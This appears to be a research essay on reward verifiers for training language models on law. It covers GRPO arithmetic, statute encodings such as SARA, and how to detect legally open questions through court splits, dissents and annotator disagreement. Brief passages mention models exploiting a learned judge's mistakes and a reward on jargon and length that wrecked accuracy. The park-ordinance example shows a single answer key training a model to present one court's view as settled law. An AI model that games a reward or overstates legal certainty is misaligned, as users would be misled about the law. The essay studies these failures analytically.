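# Verifier designs that encode legal indeterminacy instead of resolving it

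## How a statute becomes a reward, and what a single answer key leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model using the results of a program, called the verifier, that checks the model's answers. The verifier may compare a final number with the known solution in mathematics, or run the model's code against a set of tests in programming. Since about 2025, several research groups have applied the method to law, where the verifier usually compares the model's answer with one reference answer, the answer key.

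Many legal questions suit a single answer key. Calculating the tax on a given income may take pages of rules, but the rules permit exactly one figure, so the question is determinate however hard it is. Other questions are open because courts disagree, a statute uses a vague term, or no rule covers the case. The legal materials then permit more than one answer or supply none, which a key with a single entry cannot represent. To represent it, some verifier designs accept a set of answers, ask for an answer per jurisdiction, add an explicit verdict of "indeterminate", or give partial credit for naming the authorities that conflict. Several of these designs exist only as proposals.

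### Training against a verifier

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual lookup and games, but not law, as domains where a program can check correctness. It favors this kind of fixed check because it replaces a learned judge of quality, whose mistakes a model could exploit. But the handbook says an answer can still pass the check without being right.

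For each training question, the model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The verifier scores every answer. An update to the model's weights then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely before training moves to the next question. This process reinforces whatever scores well, without showing the model how to reach the right answer.

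Most of the legal runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues published in 2024, or a close variant. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same question. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese law, give the central formula:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

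A positive advantage raises an answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two other terms in the objective limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from its starting point.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a tax question, two right and six wrong, and the verifier assigns a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if a right answer earned 10 points instead of 1, or if the verifier subtracted a point from every reward. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Heydari and Leowald (2026) therefore propose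 resampling groups that fail uniformly and discarding groups that pass uniformly in *Closing the Loop*, an untested proposal to train models on formally encoded law.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a less obvious effect on small rewards. Suppose the verifier also gives 0.2 for some lesser achievement. In a group where one answer gets 0.2 and the other seven get 0, the mean is 0.025, the standard deviation is 0.066, and the advantage of the 0.2 answer is 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer with a reward of 1 would get. If the group instead has two correct answers, the 0.2 answer and five failures, the mean rises to 0.275 and the 0.2 answer's advantage falls to −0.18. The same response with the same score therefore becomes much more likely on a question the model cannot yet solve and slightly less likely on one it sometimes can. A variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but skips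 the division. The two advantages are then 0.175 and −0.075, so the sign still flips, but the small reward has only a small effect.

### Statutes as answer keys

Someone has to supply the right answer. When the result can be computed from the rules, a programmer can do this by writing the statute as executable code (an encoding) and running it on the facts of a case.

The best-known example is SARA, a tax dataset that Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), well before anyone used such encodings as rewards. They simplified nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and translated them by hand into Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. Each subsection became one rule, true if the subsection applies and false if it does not. They wrote the facts of each case as short statements,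 such as that a marriage exists, that Alice and Bob are the parties to it, and that it began on 24 January 1993. A question such as how much tax Alice owes for 2017 became a query to the program. The program correctly answers all 276 cases with a yes-or-no answer and all 100 that ask for an amount.

An encoding can also make new questions easy to produce. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes new versions of SARA, one of which changes the numbers in the tax cases by up to 30 per cent, in both the text and the Prolog, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. The paper also treats the new data as material for future training.

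Holzenberger and colleagues acknowledge the "open texture" of statutory language, meaning that its general terms have uncertain edges, and say that legal reasoning usually also involves interpreting regulations and earlier decisions. Their dataset is built to avoid most of this. It covers sections with good support in Treasury regulations, and *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes the edited text as "self-contained and unambiguous". More importantly, where the statutes do not define a term such as marriage or residence, the encoding treats it as a basic fact, asserted by whoever wrote the case. A person has therefore decided whether a doubtful arrangement counts as a marriage before the program runs.

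*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea on a larger scale to US bankruptcy law. A person who files for bankruptcy may protect some property from creditors, for instance up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle, and the categories and limits differ by state. The system contains encoded exemption statutes from federal law and five states, and more than 500 assets that experts have labelled with every exemption that fits. It generates a fact pattern, then searches all the lawful ways of assigning exemptions to assets for the one that leaves the least value unprotected, and uses that result as the answer key. Servantez and colleagues used the resulting benchmark of 9,765 questions to test 13 models, not to train one.

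They exclude provisions that depend on subjective standards, such as a requirement that an item be "reasonably necessary", and provisions whose logic their format cannot express. They also rewrite statutory text to remove latent ambiguity. One limitation they list is that objectively correct tasks do not reflect the ambiguity common in practice. This seems sensible for a test of multi-step reasoning, because a wrong answer then points to a fault in the model rather than a dispute about the law. It is a poorer basis for training a model that people will ask about real statutes, which still contain subjective standards and ambiguous wording.

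### What recent legal training runs reward

Cai and colleagues' training run is the clearest recent example of a reward based on a single answer key. They trained on Chinese legal multiple-choice questions, many of them from bar examinations. A response earns 0.9 for matching the reference answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. A second language model also grades the reasoning from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and this grade is weighted by 0.1. A response with the wrong choice can therefore earn at most 0.3 out of 1.2. Since the reasoning is also graded against the reference answer, a well-argued case for a different reading gains little from that grade.

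*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a statute as a reward. The benchmark combines SARA with airline baggage rules, state housing law and immigration appeals, and the model has to write the Prolog encoding from the text of the rules. The verifier runs the program and gives a reward of 1 if the output matches the label and 0 if the code runs but gives the wrong answer. Code that fails to run receives up to 0.2, depending on how many of its predicates (named relations) also occur in a reference program. Dr. GRPO on top of other fine-tuning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hard airline questions from 15.9 to 60.4 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. No trained version reached 10 per cent on the hard SARA amounts. Models of this size are therefore far from solving determinate law, and a verifier for open questions has to work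 with models that also miscalculate amounts.

Dou and colleagues prepared their data in a way that removes some legal indeterminacy. To find hard questions, they ran three frontier models twice on every problem and marked any problem with at least one failure. Human reviewers then removed the noisy or ambiguous ones. On an open question, models would be likely to give answers that don't match a single label, so this procedure would tend to find such questions and then delete them. The immigration appeals have only two labels, accepted and dismissed. An appeal that the office sent back for further work counts as accepted, although the office could not yet give a final decision on the benefit.

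*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its answers for Chinese statutory law from judicial documents, and its main rewards are accuracy and F1 (a measure of overlap) against those answers. Six auxiliary rewards, for things like citation format and whether a cited statute exists, switch on one at a time and switch off when they stop helping. Supervised training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a Chinese judgment benchmark from 0.641 to 0.767, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.779. The answer key is whatever the deciding court held, which is a reasonable standard for what happened in a case but records one court's answer even where another court would have differed.

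*LexReward* (2026) trains reward models to grade style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning without a reference answer at scoring time. This removes the single answer but relies on a learned judge again. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) left correctness out of the reward entirely. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, in groups of eight, and rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, almost entirely because the share of properly formatted answers fell from 0.900 to 0.109. Sahoo and Shenk cannot say whether the model had learned not to commit itself or whether its longer text ran into the length limit before the answer line. Either way, there is a strong case for some check on the legal result, but it is hard to decide what that check should accept.

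### A park ordinance and four questions

An invented ordinance, for example, forbids keeping a vehicle in a public park overnight. The charge per vehicle is $50 a night for the first seven nights and $100 a night after that. The ordinance does not define "vehicle". (It adapts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example, "no vehicles in the park", which Heydari and Leowald also use, with a motorised scooter as the doubtful case.) The appeal court of one region, the North, has held that electric scooters are vehicles, while the appeal court of another, the South, has held that they are not. No court elsewhere has ruled, and the questions do not say where the park is.

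| Question | Facts | Result | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One car, 3 nights | $150 | Easy, determinate |
| B | Three cars, for 5, 9 and 30 nights | $3,450 | Harder, determinate |
| C | One electric scooter, 3 nights | $150 in the North, $0 in the South, unsettled elsewhere | Easy to compute, open |
| D | Three electric scooters, for 5, 9 and 30 nights | $3,450 in the North, $0 in the South, unsettled elsewhere | Harder, open |

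For question B the three charges are $250, $550 and $2,650. The 9-night car, for example, costs seven nights at $50 and two at $100. A model can err here by applying the seven-night threshold to the total number of nights instead of to each car. Question C repeats the facts of A with a scooter in place of the car, and D makes the same change to B, so difficulty and openness vary separately.

An encoding of the ordinance handles A and B without trouble. For C and D its author has to add a line on scooters, and whichever way that line goes, the program returns one figure. With a verifier that accepts only that figure, the scores on question C are these:

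| Answer to question C | Key follows the North | Key follows the South |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | 1 | 0 |
| $0 | 0 | 1 |
| $150 in the North, $0 in the South, unsettled elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
| The law does not settle this | 0 | 0 |
| $300, through an arithmetical slip | 0 | 0 |

The third answer is the most accurate account of the law, but it gets no reward under either key. Suppose the key follows the North and the model writes eight answers: four of $150, two of $0, one that sets out the split between the courts, and one of $300. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four answers of $150 get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, including both the accurate account and the mistaken $300. Repeated updates push the model towards $150 until all eight answers agree and the group no longer produces any signal. By then the model has learned to wrongly present one court's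 holding as settled law everywhere. The handbook allows for a different failure, in which a weakness in the check is exploited. Here the verifier compares the answers with the key correctly, and the error is in the key itself.

The arithmetic in question D makes the problem even harder to notice, because rising scores would look like a model getting better at a hard question. Suppose the key is the same and, of eight answers, one reaches $3,450, five contain calculation errors, one is $0, and one gives $3,450 for the North and $0 for the South. The $3,450 answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38. Training treats the split answer as a miscalculation, even though it contains the right sum and both holdings.

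A key that follows the South has a different defect. It makes the answer to D $0, which takes no arithmetic, so a model that has learned the South's ruling scores the same as one that writes $0 to avoid the calculation. The choice of reading therefore changes how difficult the question is as well as which answer gets credit.

Answer keys taken from decided cases might contain both readings, for instance $150 in 60 per cent of the scooter cases and $0 in the other 40 per cent. If the questions do not reveal the court, answering $150 earns 0.6 on average, answering $0 earns 0.4, and accurately describing the split earns 0. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to state the more common reading as if it were the only one. More data of the same kind would not help, because describing the split would still earn 0 whatever the proportions.

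The remaining option is to leave C and D out, as SARA and OpenExempt do with questions of this kind. The model is then never trained on a false key. But on A and B, an answer that begins "it depends on the court" is wrong and rightly scores 0, so the model often loses reward for such an answer and never gains any. A test set without ambiguous cases cannot measure how far the habit of avoiding such answers carries over to a first question about a scooter.

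## What makes a legal question indeterminate

No reading of the park ordinance supports the answer of $300 to question C. Outside the North and the South, the law leaves open whether three nights with an electric scooter cost $150 or nothing, but it excludes every other figure. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, distinguished this situation from one in which a court could lawfully reach any result at all. He compared the set of all imaginable results of a case with the set of results that fit the legal materials:

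- The law is determinate for the case if exactly one result fits.
- It is underdeterminate if the results that fit are a subset of the imaginable ones and not identical with them.
- It is indeterminate if every imaginable result fits.

Read literally, the middle definition also covers cases where only one result fits, or none. "Underdeterminate" therefore has to mean that several results fit, but not all. Later writers often call both kinds of law indeterminate.

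A verifier can reject some answers to an underdeterminate question. On question D, it can accept $3,450 and $0 and reject the $4,050 that comes from pooling the 44 nights. If the law were indeterminate in Solum's strict sense, every figure would pass and the model would learn nothing from the scores.

The definitions also depend on what counts as a result. Solum's *Indeterminacy* (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004) counts the reasoning in the court's opinion as part of the result. Two courts that each charge $150 for a scooter, one because it has a motor and the other because it blocks the path, would then reach different results, and very few cases would be determinate. A verifier that scores sums of money needs a narrower definition, under which a question is determinate if the law permits only one answer, even if lawyers could justify that answer in different ways.

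Solum argued against the claim, associated with the Critical Legal Studies movement of the 1980s, that any result in any case can be legally correct. His counterexample is a man who spends an afternoon on a Californian beach, reading and talking with friends about politics. On those facts, no legal argument makes him guilty of monopolising trade under the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute. Someone could add a conspiratorial conversation to the story, but having to add it shows that the original facts settled the question.

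*The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* (Pi, 2023) defends the strong claim with two theorems meant to show that neither precedents nor statutes can limit the legally correct outcomes of a dispute. Any pattern in the decisions must then have causes outside the law. If Pi is right, $9,000 for one car for three nights is as correct as $150, and an answer key can only record how courts behave. The beach example is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

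It is less clear how often courts face open questions. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard, meaning that the rules do not determine the outcome. Economic models of litigation predict the opposite, because parties should settle easy disputes before trial. Dissent rates do not measure the true share of hard cases. If the economic models are right, open questions make up a larger share of answer keys drawn from judgments than of everyday legal advice.

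### Where the openness comes from

A legal question can be indeterminate because a rule's terms are vague. The standard account is H.L.A. Hart's, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car or a bus, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Hart calls this uncertainty at a rule's edges "open texture". Elsewhere he calls the clear cases the rule's "core of settled meaning" and the unclear ones its "penumbra of doubt".

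Hart argues that careful drafting cannot remove open texture, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have no settled aim for cases they never imagined. A council that bans cars has preferred quiet to driving, but it has not chosen between quiet and the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car. Rules of interpretation reduce the doubt but cannot end it, because they also use general words that need interpreting. A court deciding the toy car case therefore makes a choice, which it can defend by pointing to relevant similarities with the plain cases.

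The scooter's legal status is indeterminate wherever no court has ruled on it. A programmer who adds a line on scooters to the encoding makes the court's choice before anyone knows the circumstances of the dispute. Hart criticises lawyers for similarly fixing a word's meaning in advance and applying it whatever the consequences.

**Conflicting authorities.** Courts in the North and the South have ruled differently on scooters, but a trial judge in the North is bound only by the North's ruling. The conflict leaves the law open for a court that neither ruling binds, such as a supreme court above both.

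Some conflicts between decisions are only apparent. In the formal model of *When Precedents Clash* (2024), a decision that ignored a binding ruling from a higher court is *per incuriam* (made through lack of care), and later courts can discard it. Suppose a Northern trial judge overlooks the appeal court's ruling and charges nothing for a scooter. A database would then hold two contradictory Northern decisions, but the law in the North would still be determinate.

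*When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) gives a real example from biodiversity law. The Nagoya Protocol requires users of a community's traditional knowledge to share the benefits with it. The Protocol's territorial scope excludes knowledge about marine genetic resources from areas beyond national jurisdiction. A newer treaty, the BBNJ Agreement, covers those areas but does not settle how its benefit-sharing duties relate to the Protocol's. A company whose product draws on samples from both sides of the boundary cannot tell from the texts exactly what it owes the community. Nanda and colleagues class this as a conflict of obligations, though the lack of a rule relating the two treaties also makes it partly a gap.

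**Gaps.** The park ordinance sets a charge per vehicle but does not specify who must pay it. If Ana lends Ben her car and he leaves it in the park for three nights, the charge is $150, but it is unclear who owes it. A lawyer could argue that Ana, Ben or both owe it, but hardly that a passer-by does. A general rule elsewhere in the law would close the gap if, for instance, it made the registered owner pay all parking charges, so a gap in one statute does not establish that the law as a whole has no answer.

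Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, separates gaps from conflicts. Heydari and Leowald explain that a Catala rule has a general case and exceptions. If two exceptions both produce a value, the program returns a conflict error, which they interpret as an ambiguity in the statute. If no exception applies and the condition for the general case is false, the program returns an empty error, which they interpret as a gap. An empty error could also mean that the programmer has encoded only part of the law.

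Lawmakers sometimes deliberately leave a question to someone else's discretion. In Hart's example, the legislature requires an industry to charge a "fair rate" and delegates the details to an administrative body. A rate is plainly unfair if it is high enough to extort the public or too low to keep the business running. Hart sees reasonable compromises between those extremes but no uniquely correct answer.

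Suppose the park ordinance let the warden set a charge of between $20 and $50 a night for trailers. Before the warden acts, $35 and $45 are both permissible and $60 is not. Once the warden chooses $35, an answer of $45 is wrong. Under the duty of reasonable care in negligence, by contrast, drivers first have to judge for themselves what care the situation demands, and a court can tell them they misjudged it only after they have acted.

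### Missing facts, ignorance and difficulty

A question can lack a single answer because it leaves out a fact. "What is the charge for one car?" has no single answer without the number of nights, even though the ordinance sets the charge however long the car stays. One can test whether a question is legally indeterminate by supplying every relevant fact and checking whether more than one answer remains.

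Question C partly fails that test. If the park is in the North or the South, naming the region settles the question for the trial courts there. C is open because the park might be elsewhere, where no further fact decides whether a scooter is a vehicle. If C were limited to the two regions, the trial courts there would only need to know which region the park is in.

A model's ignorance can produce the same answer as a real gap in the law. A model that has never encountered the Northern ruling may wrongly say that the law on scooters in a Northern park is unsettled. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which four language models searched 377 treaty provisions for those relevant to 15 legal questions. The best model found 53 per cent of the relevant provisions. A system that misses so many can easily overlook one that settles a question or conflicts with its answer. They therefore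 propose reporting an incomplete search separately from contested law.

An unknown outcome is also different from legal indeterminacy. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) points out that when the parties settle a case, nobody can determine what the court would have held. A prediction dataset then lacks a label for that case, but the law may still be clear. For example, if the owner of a car settles a claim for three nights in the park, there is no judgment, but the ordinance still fixes the charge at $150.

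Legal philosophers call a case hard when the rules do not settle it, which makes it easy to confuse difficulty with indeterminacy. In their sense, question C is hard and question B is easy, although B takes much more arithmetic. A model's failure rate does not show whether a question is hard in this sense or just difficult to work out.

### Whether more data could settle an open question

Nanda and colleagues argue that legal indeterminacy is a property of the legal regime, so better training data cannot remove it. The argument needs these premises:

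1. Whether a question is open depends on which answers the legal materials permit, whatever a reader happens to know about them.
2. On some questions, the materials in force at a given date permit more than one answer.
3. More training data about those materials does not change them.

A model with complete knowledge of the law would therefore still find more than one permitted answer. The third premise holds only if the date stays fixed, because a new appeal ruling on scooters, though it would reach the model as data, would settle the question by changing the law. More decisions might also help a model predict what a particular judge will do, without making that result the only lawful one.

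The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the second premise. He held that even a hard case has, in principle, a right answer that proper interpretation can discover. He thought judges are bound by the principles that justify past decisions as well as by the written rules. A judge in a region without a ruling on scooters would ask which reading follows from the best justification of the ordinance and of related decisions. For example, if the ordinance is best understood as keeping the paths clear at night, a small scooter parked on the grass might fall outside it. If Dworkin is right, the set of $150 and $0 contains one wrong answer, and the question only seems indeterminate because nobody knows which answer is right.

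Dworkin's view is a serious objection to the second premise, but it does not help the writer of an answer key choose the right entry. Two judges could read every relevant text and still disagree about which justification is best, and a model could not determine which of them is right from more text alone. His view matters more for what an accurate answer may claim. If he is right, it is false that the law permits both results, even though no court has settled which reading is correct.

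Lawson (1996) defines indeterminacy as the extent to which a legal theory fails to provide knowable answers. By that definition, a question that has a right answer is still indeterminate if nobody can identify the answer. Similarly, some philosophers of language think a vague word like "vehicle" either applies to a scooter or doesn't, even though no one can know which. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that the choice between theories of vagueness has fewer consequences for law than many writers suppose.

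The right-answer thesis is least convincing where the law grants discretion. If the ordinance allows the warden to charge anything from $20 to $50, it is odd to insist that one amount in that range was legally correct before the warden chose. The question "What may the warden charge?" has a single right answer, which is the whole range. A verifier can score that answer without deciding which charge would be best.

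Even lawyers who accept the second premise can disagree about where it applies. One may think that any ordinary speaker would call an electric scooter a vehicle, while another thinks it is unclear whether the word applies. Listing both $150 and $0 in the key adopts the second lawyer's view, and listing only $150 adopts the first's. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question is open, since someone could wrongly insist that a car is not a vehicle. The boundary between determinate and open questions is therefore contestable, though there are clear cases on each side, such as the charge for a car and the warden's charge for a trailer.

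### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

Hart treats doubtful applications of a rule as choices, which leaves open how earlier choices limit later ones. In *The Logic of Precedent* (2025), the philosopher John Horty gives a formal answer that develops a proposal by Grant Lamond. A court that decides a case ranks the reason for its decision above the opposing reasons in that case. Later courts must reach results consistent with the ranking. Horty's earlier paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes courts as building the ranking together, piece by piece.

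Heydari and Leowald apply the model to a ban on vehicles in a park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for recreation. That decision ranks danger above recreation, with these effects on later cases:

| New case | Reason to call it a vehicle | Reason against | What precedent allows |
|---|---|---|---|
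| Motorised scooter | Danger | Recreation | The court must call it a vehicle |
| Child's tricycle | None | Recreation | The court must not call it a vehicle |
| Ambulance | Danger | Emergency use | The court may decide either way |

The ranking explains the result for the scooter, because exempting it would put recreation above danger. The tricycle doesn't require the ranking, because no reason supports prohibiting it. No earlier court has weighed emergency use, so the ambulance falls in the permitted band, which contains the cases that precedent allows a court to decide either way.

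If the court exempts the ambulance because of its emergency use, the ranking then places emergency use above danger. A later court must also exempt a fire engine if the same two reasons apply. Each such decision moves some future cases out of the permitted band. Heydari and Leowald expect the band to narrow as precedents accumulate, which would increase the share of questions for which a verifier can accept only one answer.

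That expectation holds for a fixed list of reasons, but a new reason can reopen a question that seemed settled. If a rider folds up a scooter and carries it through the park in a bag, the moped decision does not establish whether danger outweighs recreation and portability together. A court may therefore distinguish the folding scooter from the moped and exempt it, or extend the ban to cover it.

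Conflicting decisions can also make more cases indeterminate. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a version of Horty's model, sketched by Horty himself, for precedents that already contradict one another. In this version, a court may decide a case in any way that adds no new contradiction to the ranking. Suppose the Northern court ranked danger above recreation for scooters and the Southern court ranked recreation above danger. A court elsewhere that counts both decisions as precedents can follow either, because the two already contradict each other. If it had only the Northern decision as precedent, it would have to call the scooter a vehicle.

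Canavotto proves that, even with contradictory precedents, every new case falls into exactly one of three classes: the court must decide for one side, must decide for the other, or may decide for either. Under this model, the court always has at least one permitted decision, and where there is a gap, it has two. For a dispute over whether something is a vehicle, the model therefore outputs a set of one or two permitted decisions, which a verifier can use.

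Computing that set is feasible. With ten possible factors on each side, directly checking one proposed decision and its reason would involve 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about a million, pairs of opposing reasons. Canavotto's shortcut requires at most one comparison for each precedent decided for the other side and two for each precedent decided for the same side, so 100 precedents on each side would require at most 300 comparisons.

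A person still has to settle some doubtful classifications before the program runs, as with the word "marriage" in SARA. For example, someone must decide whether a motorized scooter that cannot go faster than a jogger presents the same danger as the moped.

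## How a verifier can know that a question is open

Question C is easy to label as open because the example states what both appeal courts have held and that no other court has ruled. With a real statute, someone has to find this out, and a verifier that rewards openness is only as accurate as its labels. Labeling a determinate question "open" makes the verifier reward the model for doubting settled law. The opposite error makes it accept only one answer to an open question, as a single answer key would.

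The usual evidence that a legal question is open is disagreement among courts, judges on one court, lawyers who annotate the same question, or language models. This evidence is indirect, because readers can disagree even where the law permits only one answer. Running an encoding of the law can also reveal a conflict, but that conflict is between the rules as a programmer wrote them.

### Recorded splits between courts

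Conflicts between US federal courts are unusually well documented. Thirteen courts of appeals sit below the Supreme Court, and each may decide a question for itself if the Supreme Court has not settled it. *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, defines a circuit split as two or more of these courts reaching different conclusions on the same question of federal law. The first published ruling in a circuit generally binds that circuit's trial courts and later panels of its appeals judges until the Supreme Court or a later panel, usually the full court, overrules it, or Congress changes the law.

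A circuit split is strong evidence that a question is open, but only in courts that none of the rulings binds. It is strong evidence because appeal judges have adopted each reading after full argument. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of AI legal research tools, includes ten questions that each concern the law of one circuit. One asks whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove intent to convict someone of harbouring undocumented immigrants. The circuits disagree, but this question is only about the Sixth Circuit, so it has one right answer. Anyone who labelled it from a list of splits alone would wrongly mark it as open.

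The lists are also incomplete. The twelve regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service catalogued 97 splits that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still in place in July 2026. It included a decision only if the controlling opinion acknowledged the split, and it chose topics of interest to Congress. The catalogue would omit a conflict that a court overlooked or explained away, as well as a vague term that no appeals court has interpreted. A question's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that it is determinate.

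### Dissents

There are far more dissents than recorded splits. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, count about 13,000 federal appeals since 1950 that a panel decided two to one and that meet their other criteria. They turned 500 of these into questions. They left out very short and very long opinions, and cases that depend on state law, which varies from state to state. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. For each question, the tested model must say which party should win.

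Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of three models every question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. They also tried o1 on 50 of the questions, although its temperature is fixed at 1.

| Model | Unstable on | Agreement with the court |
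|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) | Not reported |

This instability is a poor sign that a question is open. A judge dissented in all 500 cases, but Claude 3.5 still gave the same answer 20 times on 447 of them. All three main models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11.5 expected if their instabilities were unrelated. The models' stability scores had correlations of 0.12 to 0.18, so most of the instability is specific to each model. Gemini 1.5 was also less stable on longer questions, and length has no obvious connection with openness.

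Some evidence suggests, however, that contradictory answers from the same model can indicate an open question. A legal expert read pairs of such answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the models had weighed the arguments. In one case, Colorado withheld records of people facing traffic and alcohol charges from businesses that wanted to send them advertising. The result depended on whether the restriction was wider than necessary, which is a vague standard. We would expect an open question to have sound arguments for both parties, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, which could make a one-sided case look balanced.

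A dissent shows that a question is difficult, because a judge who read the same briefs as the majority reached a different result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses dissents as a proxy for hard questions, and adds recent split decisions from England and Wales and from Ireland. A dissent alone does not show that the law permits both results. Suppose three judges hear an appeal on question B, and one dissents, pooling the 44 nights to arrive at $4,050. The ordinance still permits only $3,450. A judge may also dissent in the hope that a higher court will overrule a binding precedent, while accepting that the precedent currently requires the majority's result.

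Judges can disagree about the case without disagreeing about the law at all. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), which studies the European Court of Human Rights, traces split votes to three possible sources: legal materials that support several interpretations, a complicated account of the facts, and controversial social or political factors for which the judges may find no precisely fitting legal explanation. A complicated set of facts doesn't make the law open. (On Dworkin's view, no dissent would show that the law is open, since one side is always mistaken.)

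Even when the question was open, a dissent shows only that it was open before the ruling, because the majority's published opinion then binds later panels in the same circuit. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme say a good model should agree with the court slightly more than half the time, partly because the ruling moved the law towards the winning side. A unanimous decision doesn't prove that the question was settled. Three judges could all exempt an ambulance from a vehicle ban even though precedent allowed them to decide either way.

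### Disagreement among lawyers

Asking several lawyers the same question does not depend on which disputes happen to reach an appeal court. It does depend heavily on how the question is put. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts answered users' questions from the text of apps' privacy policies and agreed on 74 per cent of them. The paper breaks down the other 26 per cent:

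| Source of the disagreement | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| What the user was asking | 11% |
| Which passages count as evidence of a practice | 4% |
| What the policy means | 3% |
| Whether to give a partial answer | 2% |
| Other legitimate reasons | 6% |

Only about one disagreement in nine was about what the policy meant. More often, the experts understood a question like "who can contact me through the app" in different ways. Labelling every disputed item as open would therefore identify more unclear questions than unclear policies.

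Lawyers can also have different thresholds for saying yes. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law decided whether a passage from a judgment implicitly applied a given article of law. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 passage-article pairs (33.4 per cent). One said yes to 67 per cent of the pairs and the other to 50 per cent, so the first must have said yes in about three-quarters of the disputes. The paper connects the disputed pairs with Hart's penumbra, and some probably belong there, but a generally more lenient annotator would produce the same pattern.

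Missing information is another cause of disagreement. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reports that experts who marked the passages relevant to a case's outcome wanted to know more about what the applicant had alleged. For Article 6, the article number alone was not enough for them to annotate precisely. As with the car and the unstated number of nights, supplying the missing fact might end the disagreement.

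A labelling team can test for some of these causes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Chen and Zhang, who measured each annotator's own uncertainty separately from the differences between annotators. Adding context addressed the uncertainty, and deliberation addressed the differences. For legal labels, the team could supply the missing facts, let the lawyers compare the authorities they relied on, and count only the disagreement that remains. The discussion would show, for example, if one lawyer had missed the Northern ruling.

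It would also help to ask lawyers which answers a court could lawfully give. A lawyer who would personally charge $150 for the scooter may still accept that a court outside the two regions could charge nothing. Asking only for the best answer would hide this, and the question would look settled if ten lawyers all preferred $150.

### Panels of language models

Lawyers are expensive, so a panel of models is an attractive substitute. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the most developed version. They imagine a set of "reasonable interpreters", each of whom reads a rule by some strategy and judges whether the conduct in a scenario complies with it. A strategy is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and reaches its judgment without contradicting itself. The measure of disagreement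 is the Shannon entropy of the judgments:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give judgment y. For a panel of ten that splits seven to three:

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 bits

A unanimous panel has an entropy of 0 and an evenly divided one has an entropy of 1. A panel of ten with one dissenter already has an entropy of 0.47.

He and colleagues treat the entropy as an approximation of how ambiguous the rule is in that scenario. This works only if the interpreters make few mistakes. If seven models answer $150 to question C and three answer $0, the entropy is 0.88. It is also 0.88 if seven answer $3,450 to question B and three answer $4,050, although that disagreement is about arithmetic.

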